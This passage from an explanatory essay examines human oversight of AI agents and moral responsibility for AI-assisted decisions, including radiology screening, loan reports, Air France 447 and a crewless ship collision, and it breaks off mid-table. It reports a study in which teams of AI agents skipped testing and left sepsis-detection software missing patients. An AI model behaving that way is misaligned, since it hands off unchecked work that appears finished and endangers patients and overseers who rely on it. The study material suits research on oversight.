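Whether these pairs achieved synergy depends partly on how the AI is scored alone. Pairs using Llama, which was right 39 percent of the time alone, did better than either the person or the model alone. Pairs using GPT-4o did too by Riedl and Weidmann's figures, which put the model alone at 71 percent. But by Kong and colleagues' figures, GPT-4o alone scored 88 percent, compared with 85 percent for its pairs. If the 71 percent figure understates what GPT-4o can do in a conversation, there is also less support for another of Riedl and Weidmann's findings, that people improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself.

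### Approving an agent's steps

An agent that asks permission before each action gives the person many chances to stop a mistake, but people rarely use them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, approve 97 percent of its requests to act but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes.

Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. A better test is whether people notice a request that they should refuse. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

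The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the decline over a session fits the older vigilance research that Bainbridge cited, and a check that catches 5 percent of errors is worth very little in the cost comparison.

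A bank could therefore get more protection from permissions than from approvals. An agent that has no access to outgoing mail cannot send a letter by mistake, even if the officer is tired. The bank could save approval requests for the few steps that matter and are hard to undo. The high rejection rate for plans suggests people pay more attention to a proposal for the whole job, although some rejections may reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan.

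Experienced users approve fewer steps one by one. In data from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with 750 did so in more than 40 percent. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages.)

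Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but an agent that no longer stops for approval also gives its user more work to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

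The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are a form of deferral within a delegated task, and they have the same weakness as other deferral, because an agent that misreads a pay slip without any sign of doubt will not ask about it.

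*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who checks an assistant's code closely after it makes mistakes and less closely once it proves reliable again. This is sensible for common errors, because checking catches fewer of them as the agent improves. But the officer can learn very little from 200 good reports about an error that occurs once in 1,000 reports and costs $20,000.

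### How much of the work to keep

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared a person who reviews every decision with one who only gives occasional guidance. In the experiment, 69 people in a classroom played a game in which they repeatedly ordered stock for a shop. They earned money on each sale and paid to store unsold stock. Deliveries could take several periods, and some orders never arrived.

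A standard optimisation method used past demand to calculate how much to order. A language model could read the method's result along with the product description and the calendar, then make its own recommendation. Each participant played three products, each under a different arrangement. The table gives average profit on a common scale.

| Who decided the orders | Score |
|---|---|
| Optimisation method alone | 0.376 |
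| Person, advised by the optimisation method | 0.466 |
| Language model, advised by the optimisation method | 0.482 |
| The same language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by both | 0.534 |

People who saw both recommendations and made every order themselves did best. Baek and colleagues put the better of the two baselines at 0.484, averaged over the three products, so the pair gained about 10 percent over that baseline. This is synergy, although the "person alone" in the comparison also had the optimisation method's advice, and no group played without any help.

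When participants handed the ordering to the language model and commented only every four periods, the result was no better than the model's alone. Order records show that people departed from the model's advice when demand suddenly changed, when a fashion season was ending and when earlier orders seemed to have gone missing. The periodic comments may not have helped because people could notice such problems too late, and the model then had to turn the comments into orders. Baek and colleagues say that stronger models or more frequent guidance might close the gap. The scores also leave out the participants' time, which a shop would have to pay for.

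An average gain could arise without anyone beating both baselines, if weak players copied the AI and strong players ignored it. Each participant played each product in only one arrangement, so the researchers could not measure anyone's gain directly. They instead proved a lower limit on the share of people who gained:

share who gained ≥ the largest value, over all scores x, of F(x) − G(x)

If the better of a person's own score and the AI's is 0.5 or less for 70 percent of people, but only 10 percent score that low when working with the AI, at least 60 percent must have gained from working with it. For the three products, the estimated minimum shares who gained were 60, 30 and 36 percent. These are probably too high, because each is the largest gap found between two groups of about 20 people, and chance alone tends to produce some gap. The average gain for an individual was clearly above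 zero for only one of the products.

The consultants in another experiment decided for themselves how much to hand over. As Walsh, in *3 ways to use AI*, describes it, 244 junior staff at Boston Consulting Group had to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment, and explain the choice in a memo to its chief executive. They had interview notes, business data and a tool built on GPT-4, which they could use as they liked. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, sorted the consultants into three patterns by who chose what to do and who chose how to do it. (Their "centaur" is a person with a particular way of working, whereas in chess the word means the whole human-computer team.)

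| | Centaur | Cyborg | Self-automator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consultants | 14% | 60% | 27% |
| Who chose what to do | Consultant | Consultant | AI |
| Who chose how to do it | Consultant | Largely the AI | AI |
| Typical use | Asks for a formula, then does the calculation | Works through each step in conversation | Pastes in all the data and asks for the memo |
| Accuracy of recommendation | Highest | Lower | Lower |
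| Persuasiveness of memo | High | High | Lowest |
| Skills gained | Knowledge of the subject | Skill at using AI | Neither |

*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44 percent of the self-automators, or about 12 percent of all the consultants, submitted the AI's output unchanged. The other self-automators made only superficial edits. These consultants knew that researchers were recording their work, so the share submitting unchanged output may be higher in an ordinary office.

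Cyborgs checked more, but some did so by asking the AI whether its answer was right, and were convinced when it confidently justified a wrong one. When the same model writes and reviews an answer, its errors in the two roles are highly correlated, so the review is likely to repeat a mistake in the answer.

Candelon and colleagues recommend that companies encourage centaur behaviour when accuracy matters most. The experiment only weakly supports this, because the consultants chose for themselves how to work with the AI. The centaurs, about 34 people, may have done the analysis themselves because they were already good at it. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and handing over the whole analysis would reduce accuracy less with an AI that was seldom wrong. The finding on skills has some independent support from Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiment, in which programmers with an AI assistant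 learned less about a new library.

AI can also let people delegate work outside their own field. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which professionals using AI produced balanced solutions whatever their background. This is useful to a company, but specialists may be least able to check the parts they could not have written themselves.

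### Delegating to several agents

A person can also delegate to a team of agents that divide the work, but the team may do less checking than a single agent would. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a single agent and a team of nine agents (one manager and eight programmers) to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. No program could meet both targets in the instructions, which were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000.

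With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. With the older Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. Agents in teams less often tested the complete program on real data, discovered that it missed patients, or tried to fix the problem once they had found it. Across the five models tested, these three lapses accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this behaviour diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group fail to help. The term does not imply here that the agents are morally responsible.

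Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, usually did. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. The gaps were smaller in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, and the lapses explained them less well. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model classified their behaviour, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

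If the bank splits a credit report among several agents, it should make one of them responsible for checking the whole report, because each section can be correct by itself while the report counts the same income twice.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a program can do much of the checking. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

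According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from axioms or earlier results. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take a person more than six months. The communities certified it as correct on November 21, after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, who is not at Anthropic, confirmed that one too in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

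In the cost comparison, a checker like Lean raises d almost to 1, and it checks every line equally strictly without depending on anyone's attention. People still have to check the specification, confirming that the theorem written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, with the usual definitions and no extra assumptions, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of some other statement. They only need to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are a tiny part of the whole.

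Few delegated tasks can be checked completely by a program. A program could confirm that the sums in a credit report add up and that each figure matches a document in the file, but not that the applicant's seasonal work will continue next year. Automated tests can check how software behaves, but usually only in the cases that someone thought to test.

Even a certified proof does not show that any person understands it. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 to address this. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, reports that AI is more often doing almost all of the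 work behind results comparable in quality to papers at major conferences.

The committee allows authors and reviewers to use AI but requires a video of an author explaining each paper. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and no author may submit more than five. The committee reports that the two previous editions drew about 800 submissions. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, had 1,665 in November 2026.

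The video is evidence that at least one author understands the argument. The names make particular people answerable for the paper, so a reader who suspects that a theorem is misstated or already known has someone to ask. Unlike a proof checker, neither shows that the proof is correct, since mathematicians have sometimes given clear explanations of proofs that later turned out to be wrong.

A video is also imperfect evidence that an author understands the work, because the author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. According to Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), a group of theory faculty has urged hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their own papers, and to consider at most three papers that each candidate has written since July 2026.

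An author can be answerable for a proof without understanding every line, for instance by vouching for the theorem's statement and the computer check. The loan officer has no such checker for the agent's report. Signing the report makes the officer answerable for it, but does not show that it is right or that the officer could explain it to the applicant.

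## What makes a person responsible at a hand-off

A loan officer who signs an AI agent's report does not necessarily deserve blame for an error in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have contributed to the outcome through their action, been able to know and consider the possible consequences, and been free to act differently.

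These conditions can be hard to apply. Suppose that screening software tags a mammogram as normal, a radiologist approves the result after thirty seconds, and the woman has a cancer that was visible on the scan. Spending thirty seconds is not careless in itself, since radiologists in Germany's PRAIM study spent an average of 39 seconds on scans that software had tagged as normal.

### Three conditions and a thirty-second approval

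Two people can both cause a harm even when either one's mistake would have been enough to produce it. Suppose a hospital recalls a woman only if two radiologists both ask for it, and both approve her scan, missing a cancer. If an approval counted as a cause only when the cancer would have been noticed without it, neither radiologist would have caused the miss, because the other's approval alone would have sent the woman home. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) recommends a different test, taken from legal theory, in which an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each radiologist's approval was enough to send the woman home when combined with the hospital's rule, and the rule alone was not, so both radiologists caused the miss.

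Causation does little to narrow down who is responsible, because many other people also pass this test. If the software's tag led the radiologists to look only briefly, the engineers who trained the software and the manager who bought it also contributed.

What a person knew, or could easily have learned, limits their responsibility further. The radiologist knew that the software sometimes misses cancers, but not that it had missed this one. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer in about 7,700 scans that the software had tagged as normal, and someone who knows only that figure has little reason to doubt the tag on a particular scan. The radiologist would have had more reason to doubt it if the manufacturer had warned that the software does badly on dense breast tissue and this scan showed dense tissue. A radiologist who had never opened the warning could still deserve blame, because the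 information was easy to get.

People can also fail to act on what they know because they assume a machine knows more. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Their captains thought the Vincennes's sophisticated Aegis defence system gave its crew information they lacked, so they did not dispute the cruiser's identification. Deferring may have been reasonable as a general habit, but the captains had evidence of their own and did not pass it on.

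Working conditions affect freedom more than they affect the other requirements for responsibility. If the hospital expects 120 scans an hour, the radiologist has an average of thirty seconds for each. Nobody forced the radiologist to approve this scan in thirty seconds, and they could have spent two minutes on it by spending about 29 seconds on each of the others. But they could not have spent two minutes on every scan. Whether it is fair to say that they should have looked longer at this one depends on whether anything distinguished it from the other 119.

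Porter and colleagues distinguish two common meanings of moral responsibility. In the first, a person who meets the conditions of causation, knowledge and control is the author of the outcome, and others can reasonably ask that person for reasons. In the second, the person deserves blame, which also requires having fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe each other. The radiologist may therefore owe the woman an explanation without deserving her resentment.

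The duty itself can be unfair. Porter and colleagues propose that a duty attached to a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A hospital that tells radiologists to examine every scan carefully and also to clear 120 an hour gives them conflicting duties. Some of the blame for a missed cancer then belongs to whoever set the quota.

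### The argument for a responsibility gap

Suppose now that the radiologist had no warning, enough time and no reason for doubt, and that the manufacturer had tested the software to a high standard. Andreas Matthias, who named the responsibility gap in 2004, argued that the less people can control or intervene in a computer system's behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. The argument has five steps:

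1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. A system that learns from data can behave in ways that its designers did not specify and its users cannot predict.
3. When such behaviour causes harm, the designers and users may all lack the control or foresight that blame requires.
4. The system is not a moral agent, so blaming it makes no sense.
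5. Some harms therefore leave nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If such a weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered, Sparrow argued, it may be unfair to blame either the programmer or the commander, because neither chose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. He concluded that using these weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes.

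Some philosophers defend the fourth step by pointing to a machine's lack of consciousness or understanding, while Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. This last reason is open to dispute, since philosophers also disagree about what makes human choices free. But few critics of the gap want to blame the machine, and most object to the third step instead.

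They reply that designers and deployers can foresee harm even when they can't predict each instance of it, as can the bank manager who raises the threshold for automatic refusal. PRAIM's figures suggest that if a hospital let the software clear 77,000 scans a year with no radiologist looking at them, about ten women with cancer would be sent home. The manager who approved the arrangement would have knowingly accepted that risk.

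But accepting a risk is not always wrong. If the software misses fewer cancers than the radiologists it replaces, the manager may have made the right choice, and the ten women may have nobody to blame. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp accept that some harms are blameless but deny that this leaves a responsibility gap. They regard harm from an acceptable risk as an accident. They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable. The people who built it, sold it or allowed its use are then indirectly to blame.

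The main question is whether something is missing when a machine causes a death and nobody is to blame. Nobody thinks so when lightning kills someone, but the hospital chose to have a machine make a decision for which a radiologist would otherwise have answered. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's argument shows that cases with nobody to blame are rarer and less puzzling than Matthias suggested, but a woman whose scan no person read still cannot ask anyone what they saw.

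A person might become responsible by accepting responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment beforehand for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Maximilian Kiener rejects this proposal in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, but argues that a person can make themselves answerable for an AI system's harm, either beforehand or afterwards. For example, a hospital's medical director might promise to explain to patients every cancer that the hospital's AI software missed. That promise would be worth something to a patient even if the director did nothing wrong. It would be worth much less from a junior radiologist who had to make it to keep their job and could not change how the hospital used the software.

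In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps may be welcome when every option leaves a serious moral claim unmet. Suppose two patients have an equal claim to the last ventilator. A doctor who chooses between them may carry guilt for the death of the one not chosen, and letting a machine choose could relieve that burden. This is a good reason not to make a doctor choose, but a lottery would work just as well. It is also no reason to excuse a misread mammogram, because in that case there was a right answer.

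Kiener has since argued in *AI and Responsibility* that AI tends to leave many people responsible rather than leaving a gap. The radiologist, the manager who set the quota, the engineers and the regulator might all have done something differently. In practice, it is then hard to decide how much each should answer for. Philosophers called a version of this the problem of "many hands" long before modern AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and slow investigation all played a part, and perhaps none would have been fatal without the others.

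A patient may find it hard to tell a gap in responsibility from an abundance of it, because in both cases everyone she approaches can send her to someone else. But the remedies differ. If several people are partly responsible, an investigation can establish what each did. The hospital has to decide who will explain the harm and who will pay for it if nobody is responsible, since further investigation won't find anyone who is.

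### The moral crumple zone

When many people share responsibility, the person closest to the accident may be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Normally the Airbus's computers would override any command that would make the aircraft stall. When ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft switched to a mode without that protection. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down.

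The design made the mistake harder to correct. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air should have been about 3 degrees. It reached 41, which the computer treated as an invalid reading, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The controls also gave neither pilot any sense of what the other was doing, and at one point, one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back. All 228 people on board died 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

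French investigators named the system's feedback, the crew's training and the crew's responses among the causes, but American news coverage focused on the pilots. A typical CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about icing in these sensors and had begun replacing them.

Elish argues that this was more than ordinary scapegoating, because the rules produce the same result even if nobody intends it. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the hand-off then goes wrong, the pilot is the only component left that can have failed. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the computers control.

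People sometimes blame the machine instead of the operator. After the Therac-25 overdoses, a *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry, and that the machine had plainly failed to work as designed. Her claim that operators could have learned of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain is a little too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one operator testified she had learned to ignore the machine's error messages because there were so many and most had nothing to do with patient safety.

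A person in a moral crumple zone may still be partly to blame. The Air France pilots had enough height and information to recover, and the safety driver in the Tempe crash could have watched the road. Elish objects that their share of the blame exceeded their share of the control. She does not say how to measure either share. Her evidence comes from a few well-publicised accidents, so it cannot show how often operators take more blame than they should.

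Porter and colleagues describe a legal counterpart, the "liability sink", in which the nearest person is also the easiest to sue. They are especially concerned about clinicians who are the final safeguard after a long chain of design decisions. A radiologist with thirty seconds for each scan is one example. The hospital can say that a doctor checked every result, and the manufacturer can say that its software only advises.

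### Meaningful human control

To avoid this, a hospital would have to do more than put a person at the end of the process. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, and in 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed it into a philosophical theory. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) restates the theory's two necessary conditions. These conditions apply to the whole system of people and machines, including the radiologist.

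The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does.

In the radiologist's case, suppose two women have identical scans, but only one has told her doctor about a lump. If the software reads only the image and the radiologist has no time to open the record, both women get the same result. The system fails to track a reason any doctor would consider important. It would also fail if the result depended on how close the radiologist was to the end of a shift.

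The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it. The system's behaviour and possible effects must be traceable to that understanding. The radiologist knows what a missed cancer means for a patient but may not know where the software tends to fail. An engineer may know its weaknesses but not that the hospital allows thirty seconds a scan. If nobody has both kinds of knowledge, the condition is not met, even though a doctor approved every result.

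Someone other than the radiologist can meet this condition. For example, the head of the screening service might have tested the software on the hospital's own scans, learned where it fails and decided how much time its users need. The head of screening would then be mainly responsible for the missed cancer.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four design requirements from the two conditions. One is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The hospital could meet this requirement by giving radiologists more time and the power to stop using the software, or by holding them responsible for less, but not by adding a sentence to their contracts. The other three are a defined set of morally significant situations in which the system may operate, compatible understandings between people and AI, and clear links from the AI's actions to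 people who know they are responsible.

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined, and the tracking condition leaves open whose reasons count. In one of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' scenarios, an employer that wants a more diverse workforce uses software to score job applicants' video interviews. The software was trained on interviews with current employees and their performance reviews, so it may favour applicants who resemble them. Neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores, so this may go unnoticed. Under the tracking condition, it would be a failure of control because the software would work against the employer's reason for using it. But the condition would not settle a conflict between the employer's reasons and an applicant's.

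### What changes when a machine takes over a person's function

The hiring software produces a shortlist, as the staff who screened applicants used to do. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, Mulligan and Nissenbaum challenge the assumption that a system's ethics and politics stay the same when one component is replaced by another that does the same job. Their model focuses on how each kind of component works and interacts with the others, because these differences can change which values the system serves.

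Suppose a hospital replaces the second of two radiologists with software that is exactly as accurate. The software still provides a second opinion, but several relationships change. The colleague could explain what they saw on the scan, while the software may give only a score. The hospital could ask the colleague to be more cautious with certain patients, but perhaps only the manufacturer can change the software, and one update can change it for hundreds of hospitals. The colleague could also lose their licence, a penalty that doesn't apply to software. The remaining radiologist is now the only person who has looked at the scan, and so the only one the patient can ask about it.

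The manufacturer has gained power over how the hospital reads scans, and the radiologist answers for more than before, although perhaps neither wanted the change. A comparison of accuracy would not show these effects. Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Through the Handoff Lens*, use the model to compare proposals for self-driving cars, and argue that each has different political and ethical consequences for its users.

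The model helps a hospital see what it is about to change, but not whether the change is fair. The hospital could restore some of what it lost by requiring the manufacturer to announce updates and explain errors. It would still need a separate argument, such as one based on the tracing condition, to decide who should answer for the software's reading.

### Whether the team itself can be responsible

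If no single person had enough control, perhaps the team did. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, because its decisions can differ from those of its members. Suppose a credit committee lends only if an applicant's income is stable and their debts are low.

| | Is income stable? | Are debts low? | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
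| First member | Yes | Yes | Lend |
| Second member | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Third member | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Lend |

If the committee votes on each question separately, it makes the loan even though two of its three members would refuse it. Holding the committee responsible then makes some sense, because its procedure produced the decision. The same would be true if the third member were an AI system.

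The argument works much better for the hospital than for the radiologist and the software as a pair. A hospital can review its procedures, apologise and pay compensation. The pair has no money and no procedure it can change, and only the radiologist can speak for it, so blaming the pair would in practice mean blaming the radiologist. Porter and colleagues also treat institutions as moral agents, but hold that an institution's agency ultimately reduces to that of its human members. On that view, it is reasonable to start by blaming the hospital when it is unclear which of its staff made the decision.

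Sven Nyholm suggests treating many human-machine teams as collaborations in which a person is in charge. The machine may act with some independence, but people set its goals, supervise it and can stop or change it, so they are responsible. The approach fits a driver who can watch the road and take the wheel. It also shows why the radiologist's title can mislead. The radiologist formally supervises the software, but the hospital, which chose its purpose, and the manufacturer, which controls its updates, do much of the supervising.

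Relational accounts focus even less on individuals. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues observe in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems* that most theories of collective responsibility require members to know that they belong to the group, to intend the outcome as a group and to contribute to it. Software can contribute but lacks the required kind of intention, and the radiologist and the engineers may never have thought of themselves as one group. Individual blame also fits badly when harm arises from interactions no one person could have foreseen.

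Lyreskog and colleagues therefore define responsibility as something one party has to another. The manufacturer, for example, might have a forward-looking responsibility to patients to make sure the software is safe. Responsibility can also be backward-looking, in that it might be fitting for patients to hold the manufacturer responsible for a missed cancer. Lyreskog and colleagues expect forward-looking duties to dominate, because their approach aims to maintain relationships and improve systems. That focus is useful to a hospital planning next year's screening, but it offers less to a woman whose cancer the hospital has already missed.

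Kropp and Renner (2026) develop a similar view in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* through the case of Noah, a boy with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A wristband measures signs of stress and prompts him to use techniques he learned in therapy before the urge to wash his hands takes over. His therapists depend on sensors and calculations they only partly understand, the engineers depend on the therapists' knowledge, and Noah's responses affect how the wristband adapts. Kropp and Renner conclude that people and machines produce the action jointly, and that none of them can bear the whole responsibility for it alone.

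The strongest objection to spreading responsibility over a network is that it may leave nobody to answer. Kropp and Renner concede that therapists, technicians and families may each assume that someone else will take responsibility. They offer seven guidelines in response, including keeping the design open to revision, looking for unintended consequences and continually validating the data processing and calibration. But a guideline to validate the calibration does not help much until a particular person has the job. A better starting place is their own observation that certain actors, none of them the AI, authorise its introduction, and that the organisation's decision to adopt it is the decisive moment. Whoever made that decision can be asked who validates the wristband.

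### A collision at sea

Porter and colleagues show how to examine a network while still considering the individual people in it. They separate causal, role, moral and legal responsibility, a distinction derived from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, and apply each kind to a fictional accident.

An operator on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship and sees that it will collide with another vessel. Before the operator can act, the connection fails and the ship switches to autonomous control. Heavy rain and salt have degraded the pictures from its poorly maintained cameras. The collision-avoidance system cannot classify the other vessel in time, so the ship holds its course. The other vessel's crew expect the ship to follow the rules of navigation and realise too late that it will not, and several of them die in the collision.

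| | Causal contribution | Role | Moral responsibility | Legal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance system | Did not classify the vessel in time | A task, but no duty | None | None |
| Remote operator | Sent no signal to change course | To avoid collisions | None for the lost signal; perhaps for not warning the other crew | Possible, if the operator breached a duty |
| Ship's owner | Let the cameras deteriorate | To inspect and maintain them | Likely, since the owner could have foreseen the danger | Possible |
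| Ship's manufacturer | Judged the avoidance system safe to install | To supply a safe ship | Plausible, depending on what it could have foreseen | Liable, in the scenario, for a defective product |

The operator's row shows why the separation matters. The operator had a duty to avoid the collision and did not carry it out, but blame also depends on whether the operator could have sent the signal. Failing to warn the other crew is a separate omission, which the operator may have been able to avoid.

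Legal responsibility can also fall on a party other than the one that most deserves moral blame. It could be extremely complicated to trace the avoidance system's failure to a particular company's mistake, so a lawyer for the families might prefer to sue over the cameras, where the fault is easier to prove.

Porter and colleagues insist that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions "unless we are to allow that responsibility can simply evaporate". They assume an answer to Matthias without arguing for it, and their own conditions allow cases in which nobody is to blame. Suppose the owner had cleaned the cameras, the manufacturer had tested the system thoroughly, the operator had radioed a warning at once, and an unusual wave had hidden the other vessel. Nobody would have failed in a duty. The families could still reasonably expect the manufacturer to explain what its system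 did, and the law could require someone to compensate them without proof of fault.

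## How much responsibility people hold, feel and are assigned

Researchers can measure three things that bear on the moral question of who should answer for a collision or a missed cancer: how much influence a person had on the outcome, how responsible that person feels, and how much other people blame them. The three can differ widely. A loan officer who accepts almost every recommendation from an AI system has little influence on which loans the bank makes, and may feel that the system is responsible for the decisions. An auditor who finds discrimination in those decisions may still blame the officer first.

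### Measuring a person's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a measure of causal responsibility based on information theory. They ask how uncertain the outcome would still be to someone who knew everything the machine had observed, calculated and recommended. They then divide that by the uncertainty without this knowledge:

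responsibility = H(Z given the machine's variables) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, such as whether the bank approves a loan, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If approval has probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 when approval and refusal are equally likely and 0 when either is certain.

Suppose the system recommends approving 50 of 100 applications and refusing the rest, and the officer follows 45 recommendations of each kind. The bank then approves 45 + 5 = 50 applications, so H(Z) is 1. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the officer's decision correctly 90 percent of the time, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47. The officer's responsibility is therefore 0.47 ÷ 1 = 0.47. An officer who follows 99 percent of the recommendations scores 0.08, and one who follows them all scores 0. If the officer's decisions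 are unrelated to the recommendations, the score is 1.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a weapon that picks out targets by itself but leaves the decision to attack to a person. They calculated the score of an ideal operator, who relies on the weapon exactly as much as its accuracy warrants. If the weapon is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator scores below 0.2, despite being able to veto every attack. The score is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or attacks unless the operator stops it (levels 5 and 6 in Sheridan and Verplank's scheme), because the model does not include time.

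A careful officer can score as low as a careless one. One officer might study every file for an hour and agree with a good system 99 times in 100, while another accepts the recommendations unread and clicks the wrong button once in 100. Both score 0.08. An officer who decided by coin toss would score 1. So would one who refused one application in 100 when the system had recommended approving them all, because the recommendations would not help predict which one the officer would refuse.

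The measure also counts only what the person adds to the machine's contribution. If the officer and the system would each have refused an applicant because of the same pay slip, the officer gets no credit for the refusal. If the formula were reversed to measure the system's share, that share would be zero, because anyone who knows the officer's final decision already knows the outcome. The score therefore does not divide responsibility into two shares that add up to 100 percent.

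The measure is also an average over many decisions. An officer with a score of 0.08 for the year may have overridden the system on the one file that led to a complaint, and so determined the outcome of that file. The measure is more useful for comparing arrangements in advance than for settling who caused a particular harm. For example, it can help show whether adding an officer to the process would change many decisions.

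### Whether people know their own share

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. In each trial, the student saw a rectangle representing an item. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green signal showed an automated system's verdict, and the student then accepted or rejected the item.

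Half of the students had an easy version, in which an ideal inspector without help would be right about 87 percent of the time. The other half had a harder version, in which that figure was 69 percent. Every student worked with two systems in turn, one right on 87 percent of items and the other on 69 percent. Afterwards the students rated how much they had contributed.

| Student's version | System | Ideal user's score | Students' actual score | Students' own rating (1 to 7) |
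|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
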